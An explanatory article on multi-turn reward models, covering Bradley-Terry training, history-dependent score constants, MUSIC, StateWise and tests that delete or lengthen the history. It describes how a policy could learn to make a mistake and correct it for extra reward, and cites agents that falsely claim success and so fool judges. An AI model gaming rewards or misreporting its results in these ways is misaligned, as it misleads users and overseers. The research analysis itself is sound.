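# Multi-turn reward models: scoring an assistant's replies in light of the conversation so far

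## What does it mean to score a reply in light of the conversation before it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI assistant's reply, giving higher numbers to replies that people would probably prefer. Developers use the scores to choose among candidate replies or to train the assistant, which the technical literature calls the policy. Reward models of this kind come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human judgements to further train a language model that has already learned to write from large amounts of text.

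Conversations with assistants often run over several turns, and the right answer at turn 3 can depend on something the user mentioned at turn 1. A multi-turn reward model therefore takes in both the reply and the history, which is everything the user and the assistant said before the reply. Some multi-turn reward models score a whole conversation at once. Much of the work on reward models, however, treats each user message as a standalone question.

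### From comparisons to a score

Training starts with an annotator, human or AI, comparing two replies to the same message and marking the better one. Annotators compare replies because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. The developer then takes a language model, replaces its output layer with a small component that produces a single score, and adjusts the network until the scores agree with the annotators' choices.

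The usual objective goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. Write h for the history, including the user's latest message, a⁺ for the reply the annotator preferred, a⁻ for the other one, and r for the score. The model sets the chance of that preference at

P(a⁺ beats a⁻ | h) = σ( r(h, a⁺) − r(h, a⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss,

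−log σ( r(h, a⁺) − r(h, a⁻) ).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points to 88%. For a one-point lead, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator agrees with the order of the scores and 1.31 if the annotator disagrees, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order.

Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Adding the same amount to every score after a given history therefore doesn't change the result. A model trained only on pairs with a shared history can rank two replies to the same history, but its scores for different conversations may not be comparable.

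An LLM judge is a language model that does a similar job, but it receives instructions along with the material to assess and writes its verdict as text. The judge prompt that Lambert reprints from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat assistants, asks the model to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. The explanation is the main reason to use a judge. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reward model that outputs a single number cannot locate an error or name its type. *RankJudge* tests judges on pairs of conversations, one of which contains a single planted flaw, and a judge earns credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the kind of flaw. However, Lambert reports that on the standard tests for reward models, judges tend to do worse than models that output only a number.

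Developers put the scores to two uses. In best-of-N selection, the policy drafts N candidate replies and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy itself stays as it was. In a conversation this can happen at every turn: Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, let an assistant draft two, four or eight candidates at each of three turns, with the winner becoming part of the history for the next turn. Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Liu and colleagues give the ideal result of this process. The trained policy's probability for a reply is proportional to

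π_ref(a | h) · exp( r(h, a) / τ ),

where π_ref is the starting model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. At τ = 1, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds of a reply by about 2.7.

Best-of-N therefore depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between them. This helps explain a result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025): a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, yet in reinforcement learning it can do worse than a less accurate one. A reward model only approximates what people want, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that optimizing too hard for its score with either method eventually makes the results worse.

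### A trip to plan

I will use this example conversation from here on. At turn 1, a user planning a trip says that she is vegetarian and has 800 euros, and the assistant agrees to respect both. At turn 2, she asks about a museum, and the assistant wrongly tells her that it opens on Mondays. At turn 3, she asks for a plan for Monday, with dinner.

Suppose the policy generates three replies, all affordable. The steakhouse reply is the most polished, with an hour-by-hour plan that includes a river walk, a cathedral and a table at the city's best-known steakhouse. The closed-museum reply schedules the museum for ten and a vegetarian bistro for the evening. The corrected reply says that the earlier answer was mistaken and the museum closes on Mondays. It moves that visit to Tuesday, puts a street market in its place, and keeps the bistro.

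The corrected reply is clearly the best, but a scorer that receives only the turn-3 message and the replies has no good way to tell. To that scorer, the steakhouse reply looks complete and attractive, while the corrected reply apologises for a mistake that appears nowhere in the input and mentions a Tuesday that the turn-3 message didn't ask about.

More training data or a larger model cannot fix this problem. A second conversation could end with exactly the same request. In it, the user said at turn 1 that she was longing for a good steak, and the assistant told her correctly at turn 2 that the museum closes on Mondays. Now the steakhouse reply is the best, and the corrected reply apologises for an error that never happened and offers her a bistro without steak. A scorer that receives only turn 3 gets the same input in both conversations and must give the same scores, so it must be wrong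 in at least one of them. The closed-museum reply is a partial exception, because a scorer that has learned the museum's opening hours could detect the error from turn 3 alone.

In *SKG-Eval*, Shil and Samui (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated individual replies more like humans did when the same rating prompt included the preceding conversation. On MultiChallenge, a test whose conversations average five turns, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.57 without the history and 0.66 with it. On MT-Bench, whose conversations have two turns, it rose from 0.63 to 0.69. One judge model and two test sets are too few to show how large the gain typically is, and a correlation of 0.66 still leaves considerable disagreement with human ratings even with the history.

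### What the history can change

The diet and the 800 euros are constraints, and they hold until the user withdraws them, however long ago she stated them. A passing remark can also set a constraint. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions a cat and asks more than 40 turns later for flowers for the home. Lilies are toxic to cats, so a list that includes them is unusable for this user. The paper's test has 209 tasks in Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 22 model configurations tested in mid-2026, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses.

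Users also change their minds. If the traveller says at turn 4 that she can spend 1,000 euros after all, a 950-euro plan no longer exceeds her budget. Shil and Samui account for such changes in their scoring system, which searches a conversation for contradictions. When a user asks for a new slogan for her coffee brand, the system drops the old slogan from the comparison so that it doesn't penalise the assistant for doing what she asked.

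Once the assistant has agreed to respect the diet, the user has reason to stop repeating the constraint, and a later breach harms her more because she has stopped checking. An assistant can also make a commitment without being asked. If it had offered at turn 1 to keep a running total of her spending, a plan without a total would fall short at turn 3, although the same plan would be fine in a conversation without the offer.

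Information already given by either side matters too. It settles what "the museum" refers to, makes some explanations unnecessary, and gives a new reply something to agree with or contradict. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that explains how to set up an e-reader and lists registration as the step after connecting to wifi. The user later asks whether, now that the wifi works, she only has to choose a book. Most of the leading models of the time agreed with her, contradicting the earlier instructions. A scorer without the history would have had little reason to object. The assistant should have stood by its earlier statement in this case because the statement was right. In the museum case the earlier statement was wrong, and repeating it would not make a reply correct. Whether a scorer should still give some credit for consistency is a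 harder question that needs separate treatment.

Finally, the history shows how far the user has got. A plan for Monday that costs 200 euros fits an 800-euro budget at turn 1, but exceeds it once the user has booked 650 euros' worth of trains and hotels. In editing tasks, progress consists of successive versions. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues include users who revise a schedule several times and then ask to return to an earlier draft, so the assistant has to work out which one they mean. A complete answer can also be wrong because of how far the user has got. Ye and colleagues include a dialogue about pharmaceutical quality control that sets formal conditions for quarantining a batch. When the user presses for a quarantine plan before any condition has been met, the correct reply records what is still pending and withholds the plan.

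A reply in a long conversation can be bad for reasons unrelated to the history. Ye and colleagues audited 1,875 conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, taken from a pool already filtered for likely problems. They found a substantive problem in 1,354 conversations. In 643 of these, a little under half, the problem matched one of their six multi-turn failures, such as a forgotten constraint or an outdated value. The rest were mostly hallucinations, tool failures, gaps in expertise, and safety or refusal problems.

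A scorer also has to decide how much a breach should count. *Hy-MultiTurn* treats some errors as disqualifying, so a reply that recommends lilies to the cat owner gets zero whatever its other merits. The steakhouse reply would also get zero under such a rule, but a rule that adds up points for detail, clarity and relevance could still rank it first.

Evaluators can sometimes write down in advance what the conversation history requires of a reply. For each test conversation, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues had annotators write one yes-or-no question that a reader could answer from the final reply alone. If the user's girlfriend has a nut allergy and the user later asks for dessert recipes, the question is whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Language models that answered these questions agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time, against 36% for models that judged from the raw conversation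 without the question. The second figure comes from early-2025 models on conversations chosen because at least three of six leading models had failed them, so it understates how well a judge can do on ordinary conversations. For the trip, the questions would be whether the traveler can eat the dinner, whether the total stays within her remaining budget, and whether the plan sends her somewhere that is closed.

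### Next-turn reward, conversation score and value

In this literature, "reward" can mean any of three quantities. They are the same when a conversation consists of one question and one answer, which may be why researchers still use one word for all three.

The next-turn reward r(h, a) scores reply a given history h, without crediting it for what happens later. Most RLHF works this way because, as Liu and colleagues explain, many methods treat each prompt as independent of the others.

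The conversation score R applies to a finished dialogue. It can be the user's rating, a record of whether she got what she wanted, or a mixture. In *COLLABLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) add a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was, then subtract a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write.

The value Q(h, a) is the conversation score to expect if the assistant gives reply a after history h and then carries on as usual:

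Q(h, a) = E[ R | history h, then reply a, then the same policy to the end ].

Some authors calculate a conversation's total reward from the rewards at each turn. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, add these up, discounting later turns, and treat a support request or a negotiation as the special case in which the only reward comes with the outcome.

The trip shows how the three differ. Let R be 1 if the user ends up with a Monday that works and 0 if she does not. Suppose that when she notices a flaw and complains, the assistant repairs the plan with probability 0.9. She is vegetarian and the word "steakhouse" is on the screen, so suppose she notices that error with probability 0.8. She has little reason to look up the museum's hours, so she catches that error with probability 0.3. These figures are invented, as are the next-turn rewards, which come from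 an imagined rater who thinks a broken promise about food is worse than a wasted morning.

| Reply | Next-turn reward r | Chance she notices the flaw | Value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0.9 | no flaw to notice | 0.95 |
| Closed museum | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| Steakhouse | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

Both measures rank the corrected reply first, but they order the other two differently. The closed-museum reply scores clearly higher than the steakhouse reply on next-turn reward but much lower on value, because she won't notice its error until she is standing outside the door. Neither ranking is a mistake, because next-turn reward and value measure different things.

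The conversation score R is a single number for the whole conversation, so we can't tell from it which replies earned it. Suppose the user receives the closed-museum reply, happens to check the opening hours, complains and gets a good plan. The finished conversation scores 1, although one of its replies was poor.

A series of good replies does not always make a good conversation. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an engaging article. An assistant that drafts an introduction and then a list of conclusions may do well on each request and still leave her with pieces that do not fit together. Asking whether to keep the introduction's tone might serve her better. A survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Single-Turn*, makes a matching distinction between tests. In a static test, the conversation is fixed in advance and the reply affects nothing after it, so the test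 can measure r. In an interactive test, the next user message depends on the reply, so the test also measures the later turns.

Value also depends on who continues the conversation. If the assistant is replaced with one that defends its plans and repairs only two in ten after a complaint, the value of the same steakhouse reply drops from 0.72 to 0.16. A transcript alone doesn't determine Q, because Q is an average over possible conversations, most of which never take place. Researchers estimate it from simulated continuations or from logs of past conversations.

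## How is a reward model trained to judge more than the last reply?

Most training data for multi-turn reward models consists of shared-history pairs. An annotator reads a conversation up to some point and compares two possible next replies, so the two versions of the conversation differ only in the last turn.

### Comparing replies after one history

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, collected comparisons like this for Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue assistant. Raters saw an unfinished dialogue and several statements that could continue it. They picked the best one, and the dialogue continued from there to the next comparison. A language model wrote the options for both sides, so raters chose the user's messages as well as the assistant's. When Sparrow could search the web, each comparison offered four replies,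 two of them based on search results. With more than two options, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes a softmax, in which a reply's chance of winning is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each reply's score.

Anthropic collected similar data in the same year, but its crowdworkers wrote the user's messages themselves. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers saw two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued with the one they picked. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons, each with a longer history than the last. The first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Workers picked the better reply when collecting helpfulness data, but for harmlessness they tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply.

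The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation history, so this choice determines which histories the reward model is trained on. When the better reply always goes forward, mistakes tend to drop out. If a worker had seen a right and a wrong answer about the museum and had known which was which, the conversation would have continued from the right one, and no later comparison would have covered how to recover from the wrong one. In the harmlessness conversations, the worse reply went forward instead. Bai and colleagues concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like, and they advised others to let the better reply go forward.

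Much of the later data also varies only the last reply or covers even less of the conversation. According to Li and colleagues, whose *MUSIC* method is described below, widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs and multi-turn pairs that differ only in the last reply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an in-house test of conversational quality that keeps only the first user message of each conversation and compares the policy's reply with a fixed one.

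### The history-dependent constant

Shared-history pairs leave part of the score undetermined, as Lambert's point about adding the same amount to every score implies. Let b(h) be that amount, which can differ between histories, and define a new score r′(h, a) = r(h, a) + b(h). The gap between two replies to the same history is then

r′(h, a⁺) − r′(h, a⁻) = r(h, a⁺) + b(h) − r(h, a⁻) − b(h) = r(h, a⁺) − r(h, a⁻).

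So r and r′ have the same loss on every pair, and training cannot favour one over the other. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) adds that the two scorers give the same best-of-N choices and the same accuracy on any test that compares replies to one prompt. Such a test therefore cannot reveal the constant.

In the trip example, suppose annotators compare two answers about the museum at turn 2 and then, for each answer, two plans that follow it at turn 3. Scorers A and B are identical except that B adds 2 to the score of every reply that follows the wrong answer.

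| History | Reply | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the museum question | "Closed on Mondays" (right) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Up to the museum question | "Open on Mondays" (wrong) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After the right answer | Plan with market and bistro | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After the right answer | Plan with steakhouse | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| After the wrong answer | Corrected reply | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| After the wrong answer | Steakhouse reply | 0.0 | 2.0 |

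Both scorers have a loss of 0.31 on the turn-2 pair and 0.20 on each turn-3 pair. No amount of data of this kind would separate them.

In the usual form of RLHF, the policy receives a conversation h from a dataset and writes one reply. As long as the policy does not write the history itself, adding the same constant b(h) to the reward of every reply does not change the ideal trained policy. In the formula for that policy, the constant multiplies the weight of every reply by exp(b(h) / τ), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. However, *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, makes different updates for two reward functions that differ only by such a constant.

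The constant becomes a problem when the policy's own replies make up the history and training adds up its scores. Under scorer A, a right answer followed by the good plan scores 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, and a wrong answer followed by the corrected reply scores 0.0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Under scorer B, the first conversation still scores 2.5 but the second scores 3.5. A policy trained on B's total would learn to give the wrong opening hours and correct them a turn later. Averaging the scores instead of adding them does not help, since the second conversation still averages 1.75 and the first 1.25. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, trains on such an average, with the policy continuing its own conversations.

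Each history's constant can affect training even when the policy writes only one reply per episode. Sparrow's policy wrote one statement per episode, but Glaese and colleagues put the extended dialogue back into the pool of histories only if the statement's reward passed a fixed minimum. The same minimum applied to every history, so a history with a low constant would have had less chance of being continued.

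### How large the constants are

A neural network does not set the constant for each conversation at random, because what it learns from one conversation carries over to similar ones. That does not guarantee that the result can be trusted. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored replies from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human-rated replies, and estimated how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts rather than between replies to the same prompt. Roughly a third of the prompts they used were multi-turn conversations. The estimated share was −0.01 for the human ratings, which is effectively zero, and 0.34 to 0.64 for six reward models. The models scored replies to some prompts much higher than replies to others, although the human raters had found them about equally good overall. Three of the six models had trained on ratings of individual replies rather than on pairs, so pairwise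 training cannot be the whole explanation.

However, the constants carry some useful information. In the older HelpSteer dataset, human ratings differ between prompts, with a share of 0.26. Researchers used each model to pick the best 30% of replies from the whole pool, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate replies. This made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, so the models had partly learned which prompts tend to get good replies. The result is encouraging for filtering a dataset, but it is weaker evidence about conversations where the policy caused the difference between two histories, because the prompts in these experiments came from fixed datasets.

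Developers can determine the constants by adding labels that do not depend on a comparison. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match the average human rating of each prompt's replies as well as the differences between them. The replies selected by their 1.7-billion-parameter model were rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by a model trained on the differences alone, although their model was slightly worse at ranking replies to one prompt (75.3% against 76.1%). Sparrow's developers used a simpler method, in which training pushed all the scores in a comparison below zero when raters marked every reply as poor.

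Another approach is to remove the constant. The reward model in the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a spoken-dialogue model, compares each reply with a reference reply to the same history and gives no absolute score. *VeriGate* (2026), a method for training on step-by-step reasoning, instead subtracts the average score over a group of attempts at the same prompt. Both methods cancel any b(h), but they also remove any information about whether the history itself is good or bad. A policy trained on the sum of these relative scores over a conversation could therefore again get a higher total reward by making the mistake first. After the wrong museum answer, a mediocre reference reply would probably schedule the closed museum, and the corrected reply would beat it easily. After the right answer, the reference reply would be decent and harder to beat.

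### MUSIC: comparing whole conversations

According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores can be meaningfully compared only between items linked by similar training comparisons, so scores from two conversation histories are comparable only if some training comparison connects the histories. Comparing whole conversations would provide such links, but annotators take much longer to compare two conversations than two replies. MUSIC ("multi-step instruction contrast") generates the conversations and their labels automatically.

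1. Li and colleagues start from Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, and take conversations of at most five turns. They cut each conversation at a random turn, and what remains is the seed history.
2. They make two copies of the seed, one for the "chosen" branch and one for the "rejected" branch. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, reads each branch separately and writes the next user message for it.
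3. In the chosen branch, the same model plays the assistant and answers normally. In the rejected branch, it first rewrites the user's message into a related but different request, and then writes a good answer to the rewritten request. The rewritten request is thrown away. The branch keeps the original message, followed by an answer that doesn't fit it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to five turns. The two conversations share a seed and then diverge, and the chosen one counts as better because of how the procedure made it.
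5. The reward model trains on the synthetic and original pairs together, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. After the researchers removed conversations that were too long, there were about 73,000 original and 31,000 synthetic pairs. The reward model started from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model with nine billion parameters.

The synthetic pairs constrain the constants within each seed. In the example of the two trips, the trip that goes through the right museum answer would be labeled better than the one that goes through the wrong answer and its correction. Scorer A gives both final turns 1.5, so its loss on this pair is 0.69. Scorer B gives the first 1.5 and the second 3.5, so its loss is 2.13, and training reduces the extra two points. The pairs don't constrain how the constants differ between seeds, because no pair connects two seeds.

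A model trained on these pairs should score the whole conversation, marking it down for earlier faults even if the latest reply is good. That is useful for choosing between two finished conversations. But if policy training adds up the scores from every turn, a fault at turn 2 lowers the scores at turns 2, 3, 4 and 5, which penalizes the policy several times for the same fault.

Li and colleagues tested the reward model with the three-turn best-of-N selection described earlier, starting from 1,000 prompts, some of them from Anthropic's 2022 data. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct wrote the candidates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the user and judged the finished conversations, comparing each pair in both orders. It preferred the conversations selected by the MUSIC-trained model to those selected by a model trained on the original pairs alone, and the margin generally grew with N. On RewardBench, a standard,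 mostly single-turn test of whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

### What the MUSIC results leave open

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations, simulated the user in the test and judged the results, so a reward model that had only learned to prefer text like Gemini's would also do well in that test. Li and colleagues acknowledge the heavy reliance on language models and suggest checking against human judgements. RewardBench does not share this weakness, but it is mostly single-turn and so gives little evidence of whether the model has learned to assess a conversation.

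The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of training data, since the baseline trained on 73,000 pairs and the MUSIC model on 104,000. A third model, trained on the baseline's pairs plus 31,000 in which Gemini spoils only the last reply, would show whether spoiling replies across several turns matters. Both models trained for 2,500 steps in batches of 64. If a batch means 64 pairs, the baseline went through its data about 2.2 times and the MUSIC model about 1.5 times, so the baseline had more opportunity to overfit. Li and colleagues themselves advise fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting.

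A more serious limitation is the kind of fault the degraded replies contain. Li and colleagues say that a degraded reply may be inconsistent with previous turns or may miss a constraint, but the prompt they print is only an instruction to write a good answer to an altered version of the latest message. When the traveller asks for a Monday plan with dinner, the altered request might be for a list of the city's best restaurants, and the reply would be a competent list with no plan. A reader who has seen only turn 3 can tell that it fails, without knowing about the diet, the budget or the museum. Since every reply in the rejected branch has a fault of this kind, the last one is often enough to identify the worse conversation. A reward model could therefore fit many of the synthetic pairs while ignoring everything before the latest message.

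### Pairs that only the history can decide

Ordinary conversations don't reliably teach a reward model to use the history either. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often answer follow-up messages in real conversations about as well when they cannot see their own earlier replies, as judged by an LLM. A comparison drawn from such a conversation will often have the same winner with or without the assistant's side of the history. Pairs made from a strong and a weak model have a similar problem. *TurnWise* (2026) builds multi-turn pairs by taking the preferred reply from GPT-4.1 and the rejected one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, or the preferred reply from a large version of Qwen 3 and the rejected one from a tiny version. The stronger model's reply is probably better in ways visible in the reply itself.

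Sparrow's developers added a randomly chosen reply from elsewhere in the data to every comparison. This helps because a reply that won in its own conversation can lose in another, so the reward model has to judge whether it fits. But a random reply is usually so far off topic that the model can rule it out from the latest message alone.

A stricter design keeps the last turns identical and changes what came before. Two trip-planning conversations could end with the same request and plan, one after a right answer about the museum and the other after a wrong answer that was never corrected. A scorer that sees only the last turn must score both the same, so its loss on the pair stays at 0.69 however long it trains. A scorer can do better only by using the history. These pairs also connect two histories, so they constrain the constants. MUSIC could produce them if it degraded an early reply and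 then gave both branches the same final turns, as long as those turns made sense in both. The conversation pairs in *RankJudge*, which differ in one planted flaw, are close to this design, but they are meant for testing judges.

Another way to make the history decisive is to keep both replies and reverse the preference. Of the two travellers who end with the same request, the vegetarian is better served by the corrected reply and the one longing for steak by the steakhouse reply. Let d be the steakhouse reply's lead according to a scorer that ignores the history. Its total loss on the two pairs is

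log(1 + e^d) + log(1 + e^(−d)),

which is smallest at d = 0, where it is about 1.4. A one-point lead in either direction raises it to about 1.6. The scorer does best by calling the replies equal, which is no better than tossing a coin. Giving it a separate term for the history doesn't help, because that term is a b(h) and cancels within each pair. The score of a reply has to change with the history.

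In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples on this principle. In one, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One essay uses verified nutritional facts and the other considers the economic effect on the food industry, and which is better depends on what the user needs it for. Existing models made some use of the added context but did not take full account of it, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on such examples did better than GPT-4 Turbo at judging with context. However, the contexts are short descriptions of a user or a criterion, whereas in a conversation a reward model also has to find the relevant remark among many turns.

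*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) comes closer to real dialogue, with generated conversations of four to eight turns in which the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A program tracks the rules in force and checks every reply, so no human or LLM judge has to label anything. In each pair, both replies have the same history, and the preferred one follows exactly the current rules. The rejected reply follows a withdrawn rule in 663 pairs and breaks a current rule in 284. *StateWise* uses the pairs for direct preference optimisation, which applies a Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself without a separate reward model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on conversations that included unfamiliar kinds of rule.

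| Pairs used in training | Current rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| Only broken current rules | 88.1% | 28.4% |
| Only followed withdrawn rules | 82.7% | 14.2% |
| Both | 83.4% | 9.4% |

When trained on only one type of pair, the policy seems to have learned a shortcut. Pairs about broken rules made it apply rules more often, including withdrawn ones, while pairs about withdrawn rules made it apply rules less often, including a few that still held. When the two types are mixed, the same formatting can be right in one conversation and wrong in another, so the policy has to use the conversation history. Training on the mixture gave the lowest rate of following withdrawn rules. The full procedure also lowered accuracy on IFEval, a single-turn test of following instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%, but nearly all of that loss occurred before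 training on the preference pairs began.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable requirements may teach a policy something similar. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports gains of 6 to 14 points on the three parts of MultiChallenge that test memory, retained instructions and edits to earlier versions. In one conversation, the original model wrote plans for gaining muscle but not for the weight loss the user had asked for. After training, five of eight attempts passed, and only those five mentioned the weight-loss goal in their reasoning.

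Both studies trained policies rather than reward models. Formatting rules are also easy to check by program, whereas recognizing that lilies are a bad suggestion for a cat owner takes more than a simple program. For requirements like that, a developer could label pairs using the yes-or-no questions that annotators wrote for MultiChallenge. A language model could answer the question for each of several replies to the same history, and the developer could pair a reply that passes with one that fails. The two replies should match in length and polish, or the reward model may learn to score the neater one higher.

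## Do reward models use the history, and what happens as it grows longer?

A reward model can receive a whole conversation and still score the reply as if most of that conversation were missing. To test this, researchers delete the history and see whether the model's judgement changes, or lengthen it and see whether accuracy falls. Length can mean the number of turns or the number of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. If the traveller pastes a thirty-page guidebook into her first message and asks for a plan, the history has some 20,000 tokens but only one turn. If she sends forty one-line messages and changes her budget five times, the history may have only a few thousand tokens, but the model has to identify her current budget. A model could be good at finding a passage in the guidebook and bad at tracking the budget, or the other way round.

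### Deleting the history

It isn't enough to check whether a score moves when the history disappears. Suppose a scorer gives the corrected reply 1.2 and the steakhouse reply 0.4 when it has the whole conversation, and 3.2 and 2.4 when it has only the turn-3 message. Both scores have risen by 2, but the corrected reply leads by 0.8 either way. Only the history-dependent constant has changed, and the scorer would pick the same reply without the history. A useful test therefore measures the change in the lead,

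[ r(h, a⁺) − r(h, a⁻) ] − [ r(h₀, a⁺) − r(h₀, a⁻) ],

where h₀ is the latest user message alone. The pairs also have to be ones that the history decides, or a change of zero means nothing.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran a similar test on reward models for mathematics, changing the question instead of the history. They had a reward model pick the best of N solutions with the original question, with no question, and with a question that belonged to another solution. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four test sets.

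| Model writing the solutions | No selection | Question shown | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8, reward model that scores the whole solution | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8, reward model that scores step by step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

In the second row, selection adds 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so most of the gain remains when the question is removed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models check whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it answers the question. But in the last column, a wrong question eliminates the entire gain for the Llama model, so the reward models do compare the question and solution when they have both. Removing the question probably has little effect because a worked solution tends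 to repeat the quantities it starts from.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found the same sensitivity to a mismatch in general-purpose reward models. They scored each reply with its own prompt and with four random ones, and its own prompt gave the highest score 94% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When they replaced the real reply with a fixed one, the original prompt gave the highest score only 19% to 21% of the time, so the models were responding to the match between prompt and reply rather than to features of the prompt alone. However, these were single-turn prompts, and a random prompt is usually about a different topic.

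A reply in a dialogue often omits information the scorer needs to judge it. Only turn 1 shows that the traveller is vegetarian, so deleting that turn removes the only evidence against the steakhouse reply. This may be why GPT-4o's ratings in Shil and Samui's experiment were closer to human ratings when the prompt included the conversation.

Deleting the history hurt accuracy more for judges of computer-use agents, which operate a browser or a desktop on a user's behalf. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 1,019 runs by such agents that people had labeled as successes or failures. A judge normally receives the last five screenshots and a text record of what the agent thought and did at each step. Without the text record, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts flipped, which implies that about 15 in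 100 verdicts went from right to wrong and about 8 in 100 from wrong to right. Part of this is noise, because running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its output, flips 6% to 9% of verdicts. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

The judges clearly used the record, but they relied on it too much. In two-thirds of their errors, they marked an unfinished task as finished. Sun and colleagues trace this to the agent's own text, which may confidently claim success at the end of a failed run. On 284 especially deceptive runs, the best judge was right 69.7% of the time, no better than a rule that marks every run as a failure. In a conversation, the assistant's earlier replies are the counterpart of this record, and a judge that favours agreement with their errors would be misusing the history in a similar way.

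### Longer inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In its benchmark, Long-RewardBench, the judge reads a question, a long text and a set of answers. It picks the better of two answers in 1,000 items and ranks two to four answers in another 900. The worse answers come from weaker models or from models that received a damaged version of the text. An automatic measure, such as word overlap with a reference answer, determines which answer counts as better.

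In a first experiment, four LLM judges compared pairs of answers to questions about a single document and to synthetic reasoning problems. With less than 1,000 tokens of text, the strongest judge, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, got nearly 100% of the single-document pairs right. At 4,000 tokens, all four judges fell below the 50% expected from random guessing, and none recovered reliably at greater lengths. Llama-3.3-70B got 0% of the reasoning pairs right at 128,000 tokens.

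Guessing at random on the 150 pairs at each length would practically never give 0%. Tang, Ji and colleagues found that with long inputs the judges often broke the required output format or ignored the text, and a judge gets no credit without a readable verdict. Suppose a judge gives a readable verdict 60% of the time and is right in 75% of those cases. Its measured accuracy is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing, even though its readable verdicts are right more often than chance. In other outputs, the explanation contradicted the verdict, so the judge got at least some of the analysis right but named the wrong answer.

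A reward model that outputs a number can't make formatting errors in a written verdict. Two strong models of this kind already did well enough on the benchmark that extra training on long inputs added only about two points. Some of the collapse at 4,000 tokens may therefore come from writing out a verdict rather than from assessing the answers.

On the full set of pairs, which covers seven kinds of task, accuracy doesn't fall steadily as the history grows longer. The table shows, for four of the judges, the percentage of pairs each got right.

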